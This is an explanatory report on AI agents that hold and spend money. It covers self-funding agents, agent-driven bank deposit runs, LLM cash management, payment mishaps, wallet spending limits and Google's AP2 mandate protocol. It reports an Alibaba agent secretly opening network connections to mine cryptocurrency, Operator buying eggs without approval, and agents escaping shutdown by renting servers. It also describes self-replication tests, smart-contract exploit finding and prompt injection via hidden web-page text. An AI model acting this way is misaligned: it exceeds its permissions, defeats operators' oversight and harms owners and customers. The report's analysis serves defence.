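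Shops and cafés are a hard test because they have to pay rent and need people to serve customers. An agent that sold reports or software online would avoid most of these costs, so its r could be much higher, but it would face far more competition because customers anywhere could switch to a rival. In September, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets agents run a company using email, a phone, a browser and access to banking. Pion is still a preview with a waiting list, but it could produce results from many more kinds of business, ideally including full accounts.

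### Why an agent may not know its own costs

To keep r above 1, an agent has to turn down work that costs more than it pays, which is harder than it sounds. Most of an agent's computing bill comes from text that the model reads, because it rereads the whole history of the job before every action (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

If each action adds the same amount of text and the model rereads all the text so far each time, a job with n actions requires it to read n(n + 1)/2 times that amount. Ten actions require 55 times the amount and a hundred require 5,050, so the longer job costs about 92 times as much to read. Actual costs grow more slowly, because developers often charge less for text that a model has read recently and agents can drop old material. But the cost of a job still depends heavily on how many mistaken actions the agent takes.

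Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at the Stanford lab, says that agents can't predict these costs. Suppose the agent quotes $120 for a bicycle report, expecting to spend $100 on computing, but two datasets disagree and it has to spend $150. It loses $30 on a job that it expected to earn $20 from. An agent with a large business can spread such losses over many jobs, but one with only $200 and no sponsor could be out of business after a few bad guesses.

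### Markets full of agents

The shops mostly sold to people, but in *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which agents did both the buying and the selling. In one set-up, 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses such as restaurants. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when their search tool found exactly the right businesses, but did much worse as the number of options grew.

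The models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. A restaurant would then gain more from having its agent answer faster than from cooking better. But rivals can buy faster computing too, which raises everyone's costs and brings r back down. The study measured how well customers did, not what sellers earned after paying for computing, so it gives no value for r.

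Financial trading looks like a more direct route to self-funding, because an agent needs no customers or inventory. In October and November 2025, the AI company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which it gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for a little over two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 losing the most. Together, the six lost about 28% of the $60,000.

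Two weeks in one volatile market is too short a test to tell skill from luck. Newer models might do better, but one trader's gain on a derivative would still be another's loss, and both would still pay fees. A few agents could do very well at the expense of slower or less careful traders, but agents trading only with each other would lose money as a group. Trading therefore can't support a growing population of agents unless other traders keep losing money to them.

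### Who paid for the famous cases

The best-known agent with its own money is Terminal of Truths, usually called Truth Terminal, whose joke tokens rose in value to over $1 million. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, set it up and kept it running. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin in the summer of 2024. That October, someone else created the token GOAT, and people sent some of it to the agent's wallet.

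People supplied the capital and the servers, and much of the attention came from the novelty of an AI promoting a token. The agent's posts clearly helped raise the price, which shows a real ability to make money. But the $1 million was the market value of the tokens it held, not revenue. Selling all of them would have pushed the price down, and the buyers were speculators hoping to resell at a higher price. This success is also hard to repeat, since the hundredth agent to promote a joke token would get far less attention than the first.

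According to Marino and Juels, researchers developing an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba found that it had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though no one had asked it to. Mining means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. Marino and Juels don't give a figure for what the agent earned.

Alibaba owned the computers and paid for the electricity, so the agent had no costs of its own and any coin it mined would have looked like profit. An agent paying normal prices for computing would probably lose money by mining. If mining on rented AI chips reliably earned more than the rent, the companies that own the chips would mine with them instead of renting them out. The case is weak evidence about whether agents can support themselves honestly, but it shows that an agent that steals computing power can keep running on less income than it would need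 to pay for that power.

The incident is more worrying as evidence of how agents behave. Marino and Juels point out that money helps with almost any goal, so an agent might seek it as a means to another goal, even if its developers never intended this. A single case can't establish why the Alibaba agent did it, but it shows that developers can't assume an agent will leave money alone just because its task doesn't mention it.

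Some developers now build agents meant to cover their own running costs. In February 2026, the startup Conway Research released Automaton, open-source software for an agent that buys its computing from a cryptocurrency wallet and stops when it can no longer pay. Whoever launches the agent normally provides its first funds. If it earns enough, it can reinvest the money in copies of itself.

An agent can already pay its server bill from a wallet. To prove that the agent supports itself, its operator would have to publish all the agent's costs and show that the income came from customers unconnected to the operator. Blockchain records alone wouldn't be enough, because a wallet that appears to have thousands of paying customers may be receiving money from its own operator, as the census of x402 payments found.

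### Tests of whether agents can acquire resources

AI developers and governments test whether models could obtain money and computing power against their operators' wishes. Marino and Juels argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because cryptocurrency is easy to exchange for other resources. Some evaluations of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to new computers, already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

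Scores on such tests have risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests cover separate steps in simplified conditions, so a 60% score doesn't mean that a model would escape 60% of the time. Today's best models would probably score higher than those of 2025.

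Agents could also earn money through crime. Some smart contracts hold large sums and contain mistakes that let an attacker take the money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025), in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, tested models only in simulation. Among 2,849 recently launched contracts without known flaws, two models each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The computing for one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476.

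This is one of the few results that include both earnings and costs, and it gives an r of about 1.06. There were only two successes, so the next search could easily find nothing, or something worth a hundred times as much. If computing cost half as much and the finds stayed the same, r would rise to about 2.1. The lower price would also help contract owners, who can search for mistakes before launching a contract. But thieves need only one mistake that everybody else missed, and they can keep what they take.

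Stolen money makes an agent richer without making the economy more productive. But the agent could use the money to expand faster, so safety researchers care about theft even if the amounts are small compared with the economy.

### Switching off the server

Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet does not make an agent autonomous, because the people who run its servers can still switch it off, however much money it has. They list as a common misconception the idea that agents become autonomous because a wallet lets them earn, spend and "survive" on their own.

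Luna fits this description well. It has a budget and a credit card, but software compares its behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. The company's staff can then intervene over Slack. If they closed Luna's account with Anthropic, it would stop running despite the $60,000 left in its budget.

But an operator who can switch off an agent has a strong reason not to if it earns 20% a month, even if it does so by cheating customers. The shutdown argument is therefore more reassuring about an agent that harms its operator than about one that enriches its operator by harming others.

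An agent with money could also rent a second server from another company, so that shutting down the first wouldn't stop it. Whether this works depends on which model the agent uses. Claude runs only on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so an agent that uses Claude would have to keep buying access, and Anthropic could refuse to sell it any. An agent that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could in principle run on any suitable computer whose owner accepts its payment.

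A wallet doesn't give an agent the skill to copy itself or hide from its operator. But an agent that already has those skills might last only a week without money and several years with it. Allen and colleagues are right about wallets and about most agents in use today, but that doesn't mean agents will always be easy to stop. They take the danger of unstoppable agents seriously themselves.

An agent on the run would also find it much harder to do business than Luna, which has a shop, legal contracts and people who correct its mistakes. It would have to find customers willing to pay a seller they couldn't identify, and move whenever a host discovered it. If it otherwise obeyed the law, its r would probably be well below that of an ordinary agent doing the same work. The agents most likely to survive without a known sponsor are therefore those that steal their computing power or income, or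 whose owners secretly keep paying the bills.

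## Faster movement of deposits and liquidity

An agent can affect finance just by moving money its owner already has. Suppose a household keeps $20,000 in an account that pays 0.5% while another bank offers 4%. Moving the money would earn the household another $700 a year, but someone has to compare accounts, fill in forms and check again when rates change. An agent could compare rates every hour and move the balance whenever the gain is worth it.

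Most of the $700 would come out of the first bank's profit, because the bank can lend the money at market rates while paying the household almost nothing. Davidovic and Tourpe call this profit the "inertia dividend", a term from the consultancy McKinsey. Curinos, a company that sells deposit analysis to banks, estimates in *The End of Deposit Inertia?* that savings balances have historically supported as much as a third of shareholder value.

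McKinsey's *The end of inertia* predicts that agents will affect deposits first in Europe and the United Kingdom, where licensed companies can already read customers' accounts and start payments for them, and where instant transfers are cheap. A bank's net interest margin is roughly the gap between what it earns on loans and what it pays for funding. McKinsey thinks these margins could narrow by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points if 10 to 20% of consumers let agents move their cash.

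Similar predictions have failed before. Curinos points out that people expected customers to leave their banks in large numbers when real-time payments, one-click switching and high-yield online accounts arrived, but overall switching stayed low each time. Those products made moving easier for customers who had already decided to move, whereas an agent can also make the decision. But customers still have to set up the agent and trust it with their savings, and few people let agents pay for anything yet.

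### A billion dollars on one signal

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of deposits, and agents manage 20% of them, or $2 billion, for 100,000 households with $20,000 each. If a rival raises its rate and half of the agents respond by moving the money, the bank loses $1 billion of deposits.

Human customers might eventually do the same, but far more slowly. If 1% of the households that haven't yet moved do so each week, the share remaining after t weeks is 0.99ᵗ, which takes about 69 weeks to fall to half. Agents that check hourly could finish within about an hour, unless the bank limits how much each customer can send in a day:

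| Who moves the money | Assumption | Time for $1 billion to leave |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1% of the remaining households each week | 69 weeks |
| Agents, with a transfer limit | $5,000 per household per day | 4 days |
| Agents, without a limit | Hourly checks and instant transfers | About an hour |

If the bank replaces the lost $1 billion with funding at 4%, it pays an extra $35 million a year. That is 0.35% of its deposits, which is within McKinsey's range. The result depends heavily on the assumed gap of 3.5 percentage points between the two rates. With a gap of one percentage point, the cost would be 0.1% of deposits.

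The bank could also match the rival's rate and win the money back just as quickly. Paying 4% on all $10 billion would cost it an extra $350 million a year, so it would probably offer the higher rate only in a separate account that agents would find. Households without agents would probably overlook the account and keep earning 0.5%.

A fast outflow can also leave a bank short of liquid reserves. *AgentBank* (Xiang et al., 2026), a design for a blockchain-based bank for agents, explains that a bank holds liquid reserves only against net outflows and puts the rest of its money to productive use. On an ordinary day, incoming payments offset most of the outgoing ones. When agents all withdraw their money in the same hour, little comes in to offset the withdrawals.

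If our bank has $600 million in cash, it must find another $400 million that afternoon. If it raised the money by quickly selling bonds at 85 cents on the dollar, it would have to sell $471 million of them and would lose $71 million. Had the withdrawals been spread over 69 weeks, it could have waited for loans to be repaid. A sound bank can normally borrow from the central bank against its bonds instead of selling them, but it has to prepare for this in advance.

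The $1 billion ends up at other banks, so the banking system doesn't lose it. But those banks can't count on keeping it. They would have to hold more of it in cash and lend less, or charge borrowers more. Agents could therefore make bank funding more expensive and less stable even if no bank failed.

Fear can also make depositors leave, and they can do so quickly without AI. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, note that depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023. Most of the bank's deposits were above the deposit insurance limit. If agents monitored the news overnight for smaller companies, those companies could react as quickly, and a false report might be enough to trigger withdrawals.

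Deposit insurance removes most of the reason for households to join a bank run. In the United States it covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, so an agent looking after $20,000 gains little by withdrawing it because of a rumour. An agent could also split a company's $1 million among four banks to keep all of it insured, which would make a run less likely. But insurance doesn't discourage agents from moving money to earn higher rates, and it may encourage them to, because an insured customer can take the highest rate without asking whether the bank is sound.

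The withdrawals would be more spread out if customers gave their agents different instructions. One household might tell its agent to move its savings for any gain above $50 a year, which on $20,000 means a rate difference of 0.25 points. Another might want at least $300, or refuse to use an unfamiliar bank. A small rate change would then move only a few customers' deposits, though a large one could still pass everyone's threshold at once. But many people never change default settings, so the customers of one popular app could all have the same instructions.

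### Whether similar agents act together

Several official bodies worry that agents will respond to the same signal in the same way. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents with similar models and goals could make payments at similar times, which would increase the cash that banks need during the day and congest payment systems. The Bundesbank likewise says herding by similar agents could add to operational and systemic risks, although it also sees uses for agents in planning and bundling payments between institutions.

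Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She was talking about trading in financial markets, where she thought firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. On payments, her main concerns were consent, disputes and incompatible standards, so her speech offers little support for a warning about deposits.

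These are warnings about what might happen, and no bank appears to have published data on deposits moved by agents. The best available tests are simulations, and their results conflict.

Fu and colleagues had fifteen AI depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank that would survive if enough of them stayed. They could not talk to each other and saw only the bank's overall condition, one round late. The bank failed in 77% of the runs. It failed in every run with four of the seven models tested, and in none with a DeepSeek model.

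The 77% is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail, because the researchers deliberately set the bank near its tipping point, used the same model for all fifteen depositors in a run, and had no human group for comparison. But the starting conditions don't fully explain the result. When the researchers made them more favourable for four of the models, the bank survived only 3 of 20 runs.

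Fu and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the runs. Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form a coalition that locked in its members' money. Paying depositors to stay was less effective. The bank still failed about 46% of the time, partly because each promised payment added to what it owed. A real bank that raised its rates to keep agents from leaving would face a similar problem.

In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had language models act as investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. The models never withdrew when the fund was clearly sound. When staying made sense only if others stayed too, copies of the same model with the same instructions formed different expectations and made different choices.

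Simpler programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even from a sound fund. Each default they experienced during training lowered the value they assigned to staying, while withdrawing always earned a small, certain return. The two studies' results for language models may differ partly because Fu and colleagues' depositors decided repeatedly, so a few early withdrawals could lead the rest to withdraw.

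Anand and colleagues also found that language models acted more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's health. Without these estimates, the models had no basis for choosing between two equally reasonable expectations. Giving agents different information therefore won't necessarily make them behave differently.

Imitation seems less of a danger than people might expect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a repeat of an experiment on financial professionals, with language models in their place. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. They joined a cascade, in which each participant follows the others, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the humans. But when told to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd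 when that was profitable.

This is only mildly reassuring about deposits, because agents can move together without imitating each other. If a rival bank publicly offers a higher rate, fifty thousand agents could each independently and correctly conclude that their owners would earn more there.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and looked at the part of their behaviour that the asset's underlying value didn't explain. This part was more similar among more capable models, but whether models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest company effect, but if the main finding holds, agents could become more alike as they improve.

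More evidence should come from *Project Logos*, a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. They are observing language models as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS wants to identify what makes the models' behaviour correlated and explore ways to change it. A similar study of household savings would be more useful for judging the risk to deposits.

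### An AI agent as a bank's cash manager

Agents could manage cash inside banks too. Banks make large payments to each other through real-time gross settlement systems, such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain, which settle each payment individually and immediately. A bank needs money in the system to make these payments, and obtaining it ties up assets as collateral. It can save money by waiting to fund its payments from incoming ones, but this delays its own payments.

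Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could manage this trade-off without special training. They described three situations in short prompts and ran each one ten times.

In the simplest scenario, the bank had $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and an urgent $10 payment might arrive in the next period. After about five seconds of reasoning, the model chose to delay both small payments. It gave the same answer in all ten runs, and also when the researchers changed the wording or scaled the amounts up to billions.

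It also gave this answer in all ten runs when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten at 0.1%. Aldasoro and Desai see a clear precautionary motive, but the caution may be excessive. At 0.5%, delaying $2 to protect a possible $10 payment is worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar costs at least 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one, and the prompt did not specify any delay costs.

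The next scenario had payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 in the same period, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment afterwards. The model sent the $1 and held back the $2 in nine of ten runs. Aldasoro and Desai call this not fully optimal. Sending the $2 instead would have been no riskier, because either way the bank could cover the urgent payment if the incoming $2 arrived and would fall short if it didn't.

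In the hardest scenario, the model had to decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%. The bank had to pay $5 in the first period and had a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second, with a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each. Delays cost money, and the bank had to borrow at a higher rate to cover any shortage at the end. The model took 55 seconds and chose $5, an answer it gave in eight of ten runs.

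This was a sensible choice, but the model put the chance of having to borrow at 0.00045, apparently because it considered only the case where both incoming payments failed. One failure would be enough to leave the bank short. The chance of at least one failure along with the urgent payment is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8%. The error did no harm here, because setting aside another $5 would have cost more than the risk it removed. With larger penalties for running short, the same error could be expensive.

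Aldasoro and Desai also had ChatGPT's agent mode, running on GPT-5, fill in an online questionnaire about similar decisions. The agent completed the form on its own and tended to ask for human help with suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million. Newer models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but the experiments had only one agent managing one bank.

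That limitation is serious because one bank's outgoing payment is another's incoming payment. If every bank's agent held back small payments as a precaution, each bank would be waiting for money that the others were keeping. In a policy brief on the research, Aldasoro and Desai recommend simulations with many agents before any system-wide use, and warn that relying on similar models could lead to correlated behaviour.

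Agents could also bring benefits. A bank that times its payments well can make the same payments with less money set aside, and a company can keep less cash idle. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* suggests that agents could give low- and moderate-income households the kind of help with budgeting and debt that only wealthier clients used to get. It also lists liquidity runs among the risks if agents become common enough.

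Requiring a person to approve large payments would catch some mistakes, but Davidovic and Tourpe note that waiting for approval can increase liquidity risk. If an employee takes twenty minutes to approve a $50 million payment, the receiving bank may have to delay every payment it meant to fund with that money.

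## Spending limits, mandates and human approval

Requiring human approval slows payments, so whether it is justified depends on what agents do without it. Three widely reported mistakes had different causes and needed different controls.

### Three payments that went wrong

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave the agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent mistakenly gave a tip of $450,000 instead of $100, according to Marino and Juels, or about $441,000 instead of $300, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

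Pash later explained that the agent's software had crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long. After the restart, the agent still had its long-term notes but had lost the conversation about its wallet's contents. When a man asked for money to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought a few tokens to give him and checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million tokens in the wallet for the new purchase and sent them to him.

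A cap on each payment would have stopped this. At the quoted price, $300 was about 36,000 tokens, so a limit of 100,000 would have left plenty of room for tips. The wallet's software would have had to enforce the cap, because a limit that existed only in the agent's memory could have disappeared in the same crash. A list of permitted recipients would have been useless to an agent that tipped strangers. (The recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, so the headline figure overstates what they would have fetched.)

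On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth a little over $100,000. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack. But The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the agent's maintainer as saying that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that someone had broken into the agent's dashboard. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* also says the attacker reportedly got into the dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts.

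Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. If the maintainer is right, this attacker instead used the owner's controls, so even a model that ignored every suspicious web page might have obeyed. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked the transfer, and a daily cap of $1,000 would have prevented about 99% of the loss. Neither would have helped if the attacker could change it from the same dashboard, so the owner should need a separate login to change either.

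Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31 without his approval, in under ten minutes according to the AI Incident Database. It needed his grocery logins to compare prices, and the same logins let it place an order.

Operator should have asked Fowler before making the $31 purchase. OpenAI told him it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A spending cap would have blocked the purchase only if he had set it below $31. He needed a payment that couldn't go through without his approval, like those in ChatGPT Wallet.

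Operator's weakness was that its model helped determine when to request approval, so the system that made the mistake could also skip the check. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent asks before making purchases and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. This training makes an unwanted transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out, as keeping the agent out of the bank account would.

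### Limits that a wallet can enforce

The simplest limit is a maximum for each payment. If our market-research firm sets it at $20, its agent can buy the $5 dataset but can't lose $5,000 on a single purchase. At one payment a second, the agent could still spend $72,000 in an hour, so the firm also needs a cap on total spending.

The firm could set this total for each session, meaning one run of a job, or for each day. A cap of $50 per session suits the way people budget for a report, but an agent that restarts the job may get another $50. A daily cap avoids this if the wallet counts payments from every session. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can spend a full day's allowance at 11:59 p.m. and another two minutes later. The wallet can prevent this by counting payments over the previous 24 hours instead.

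Keeping little money in the wallet also caps losses. A prepaid wallet holding $200 can lose at most $200, even if every other control fails. But the owner has to control deposits as well as spending, and most of Lobstar Wilde's tokens came from strangers.

A list of permitted payees is probably the best protection against simple theft, since the thief won't be on it. But it also prevents the agent from buying from unfamiliar sellers, which is when a wallet saves the most time. A firm could instead allow payments of up to $5 to a new seller and $100 to a listed one. It should also be careful about listing a large marketplace, where an agent can buy almost anything from almost anyone.

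Delaying a payment gives the agent's owner time to cancel it. Delays are most useful for stablecoin payments, which the owner can't reverse once they are sent. A firm might let payments below $20 through immediately and hold larger ones for four hours. The hold helps only if somebody checks the payment before it ends. A four-hour hold on a payment made at 2 a.m. could easily end before anyone wakes up, so a hold until the next working morning would be safer.

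A wallet can also require multiple signatures, such as two from a set of three keys. The agent might hold one key and the finance manager another, with a backup in a safe. Someone who took over the agent would still need a second signature to move money. Giving the second key to a copy of the same agent would add little protection, because whatever fooled one copy would probably fool the other.

People can also be tricked into signing the wrong transaction. In February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that a malicious update to the interface made the theft look like a legitimate transaction. Requiring more signatures adds much less protection when all the signers rely on the same compromised interface.

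None of these rules works if the agent holds a key that lets it bypass them. A safer design keeps the key in separate software or sealed hardware. When the model requests a $5 payment to a seller, for example, ordinary code checks the request against the limits, and the separate software or hardware signs the payment only if it is within them. An attacker who takes over the model can't steal the key, but can still request payments up to the limits.

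With a smart-contract wallet, code on the blockchain can check payments. Davidovic and Tourpe give the example of ERC-6900, a technical standard for wallets that can limit the amount, frequency and recipients of payments, and require approval.

### Separating intent, authorisation and settlement

Davidovic and Tourpe build their three-layer model around this kind of check. In the intent layer, the agent works out what the user wants, compares offers and produces a structured request. In the authorisation layer, the system uses fixed rules to check the request against the user's permission, the spending limits and legal requirements such as sanctions lists. If the request fails, the system rejects it or returns it to the agent for revision. In the settlement layer, a card network, bank system or blockchain carries out the approved payment without reinterpreting it.

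For the bicycle report, the agent would decide to buy the $5 table, the wallet would apply its rules to check that the purchase is within the limits, and the blockchain would move the money. People write the rules and can write bad ones. Davidovic and Tourpe still prefer fixed rules to a language model set to give less random output, because that setting doesn't guarantee a reproducible and legally interpretable decision.

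The layered model is a recommendation, and many existing products don't follow it. Operator's confirmation step belonged in the authorisation layer, but OpenAI left part of the authorisation decision to the agent. Lobstar Wilde went straight from intent to settlement without an authorisation step.

SAFR, a July 2026 paper from Singapore, also deals with checking an agent's action before it runs. This timing is especially important for irreversible payments. But an x402 facilitator simulates a transfer to see whether it would go through, and Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have passed that test. A useful check would have compared the transfer with the intended $300 tip.

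Fixed rules also depend on the information they receive. If the agent describes a purchase as "bicycle data", a rule can check that the firm allows such purchases, but not that the file contains bicycle data. A signed description from the seller is better evidence than the agent's own account, although the seller could also lie.

### What Google's payment protocol lets each side check

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Version 0.2 changed the mandate types, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, a program that checks AP2 payments, so older articles describe Intent, Cart and Payment mandates instead.

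An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. Both kinds carry digital signatures, so the recipient can check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | User | Merchant |
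| Open Payment | Limits on amount, total budget, frequency, payees, payment methods and dates | User | Credential provider, card network and merchant's payment processor |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed order | User if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment | Payee, amount, payment method and a link to the order | User if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network and merchant's payment processor |

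The credential provider is the company, such as a bank or wallet company, that supplies the card token or other means of payment. Users sign through what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that shows them the terms and gets their consent. Because AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, it doesn't allow a language model to run this screen. The checks must also run in ordinary deterministic code.

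AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how a purchase works when the user is away. For the dataset, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates for either of two named bicycle datasets, at up to $20. An employee reads them on the trusted surface and confirms with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them with her key. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
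2. The agent chooses the $5 dataset, and the seller prepares and signs an order.
3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
4. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, which checks them against each other and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and both Checkout Mandates to the seller. The seller checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the employee's limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
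6. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

If the employee is there to approve the final order, the open mandates aren't necessary and she authorises the closed ones directly.

These checks would catch an agent that changed the price, paid a different seller or exceeded its limit, but they can't show whether the dataset was worth buying. The bank also sees less than the seller does, because the Payment Mandate contains only the hash of the order. This protects the customer's privacy, but it means the bank can't tell from the mandate whether a research agent is buying data or gift cards.

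Describing a purchase in advance can be difficult. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to check, but the standard limit on items uses a list of product IDs, not descriptions such as "close to the main stage". A merchant that is unsure can ask the user to come back and approve the order, which protects the user but means the agent can't complete the purchase while they are away.

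AP2 also has weaknesses when a participant is careless or dishonest. To prevent several purchases with one permission, agents are not supposed to present another open mandate until they receive a rejection for the previous one, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule. A credential provider can track repeated use itself, but if an agent can pay through two providers, each may not see what the other has approved.

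AP2 accepts signatures made with the user's own key or by trusted companies that provide agents. When a company signs, the seller and the bank rely on the company's claim that the user agreed. An attacker who stole that company's key could forge permission from many customers at once.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, and one of its examples uses 20000 to mean $200. But another example gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a developer entered 20000 and the bank's software read it as dollars, the cap would be $20,000 instead of $200.

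All of this protection depends on adoption. Under Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for connecting shops with agents, AP2 mandates apply only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them. A firm that wants this protection on every purchase would have to stop its agents from buying from shops that don't support mandates.

### Prompt injection within the limits

Suppose a seller hides text on its page telling agents that its $20 dataset is the only reliable one. The firm's agent buys it instead of the $5 dataset the firm needed. The price is within the cap, the seller signs a genuine order, and the agent signs genuine mandates. If the employee's limits allowed either dataset, the purchase would pass every AP2 check.

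This kind of attack has worked in tests. In a red-team test of AP2 in early 2026, simple malicious prompts changed which products a shopping agent ranked first and made it reveal private user data. In Microsoft's simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to malicious sellers under prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Newer models may be harder to fool, but an owner can't assume that an agent will resist a new attack.

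Spending caps limit how much money a successful prompt injection can take, but they don't make one less likely. A list of approved payees makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to be an approved seller or corrupt one. Keeping the agent that reads web pages separate from the software that requests payments would also help, if that software accepts only a few structured fields, such as a product ID and price. The agent could still choose the wrong product, but hidden text on a web page couldn't give the payment software new instructions.

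### Adding up the exposure

The most that a group of agents can lose before someone stops them is roughly:

exposure = number of agents × daily cap per agent × days until detection

Suppose a firm has 50 agents that can each spend $100 a day, and an attacker takes over all of them on a Friday evening. If nobody notices until Monday evening, the firm can lose 50 × $100 × 3, or $15,000. A shared cap of $500 a day would reduce this to $1,500.

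| Limits | Loss if found after one day | Loss if found after three days |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a day for each of 50 agents | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| The same, with a shared cap of $500 a day | $500 | $1,500 |

The figures assume that each cap covers the previous 24 hours. If the caps reset at midnight, the three days from Friday evening to Monday evening span four calendar days, so the losses could reach $20,000 and $2,000. Detection within an hour may not help much, because a hijacked agent can spend its whole daily allowance in the first minute. An hourly cap would make quick detection more useful.

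This is a worst case. If the attacker controls only one agent, the firm loses up to $300 over three days, with or without the shared cap. But 50 agents with the same model and instructions could all read the same malicious page, so the firm shouldn't treat their failures as independent.

The shared cap needn't restrict ordinary work much. If the agents normally spend $8 a day each, they use $400 together. If one of them spends $80 on an unusual job, the total is still only $472, which is under the $500 cap. Without a shared cap, the firm would have to give every agent either a high limit just in case or a low one that sometimes stops its work. It should still keep the individual caps, because otherwise one hijacked agent could use up the whole $500.

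A spending cap has to cover the combined spending of all an owner's agents, because separate limits add up even when nobody breaks them. AP2 tracks each mandate's budget separately, and none of its eight standard payment limits covers the total across mandates. If an employee signs ten mandates with budgets of $1,000 each, she has authorised $10,000, possibly without noticing.

Adding a payee can also increase the total an agent can spend. According to the documentation of Dakota, a payments company, each payee has its own budget unless the mandate has an overall ceiling. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anyone can add a payee to an existing mandate.

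If an agent can start 100 helpers and each gets its own $100 daily allowance, the firm's exposure rises by $10,000 a day without anyone raising a cap. Helpers should share the original agent's budget. AP2 does not currently cover the transfer of mandates between agents, so developers have to solve this themselves.

Adding up the spending is easy if all the agents use one card account or one smart-contract wallet. It is harder if some pay by card, some by bank transfer and some with stablecoins, because no single provider sees every payment. The firm could run its own budget software and make agents reserve money there before they pay. If agents only checked the balance, two of them could see the last $20 at the same moment and both spend it.

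### What approval costs

A person can notice that a dataset is irrelevant or that the agent has misunderstood the job, even when the payment satisfies every rule. But if each of the 50 agents makes 20 purchases a day, someone has to read 1,000 requests. At a minute each, that takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two people can work in an eight-hour day. Reviewers with that many requests are likely to start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

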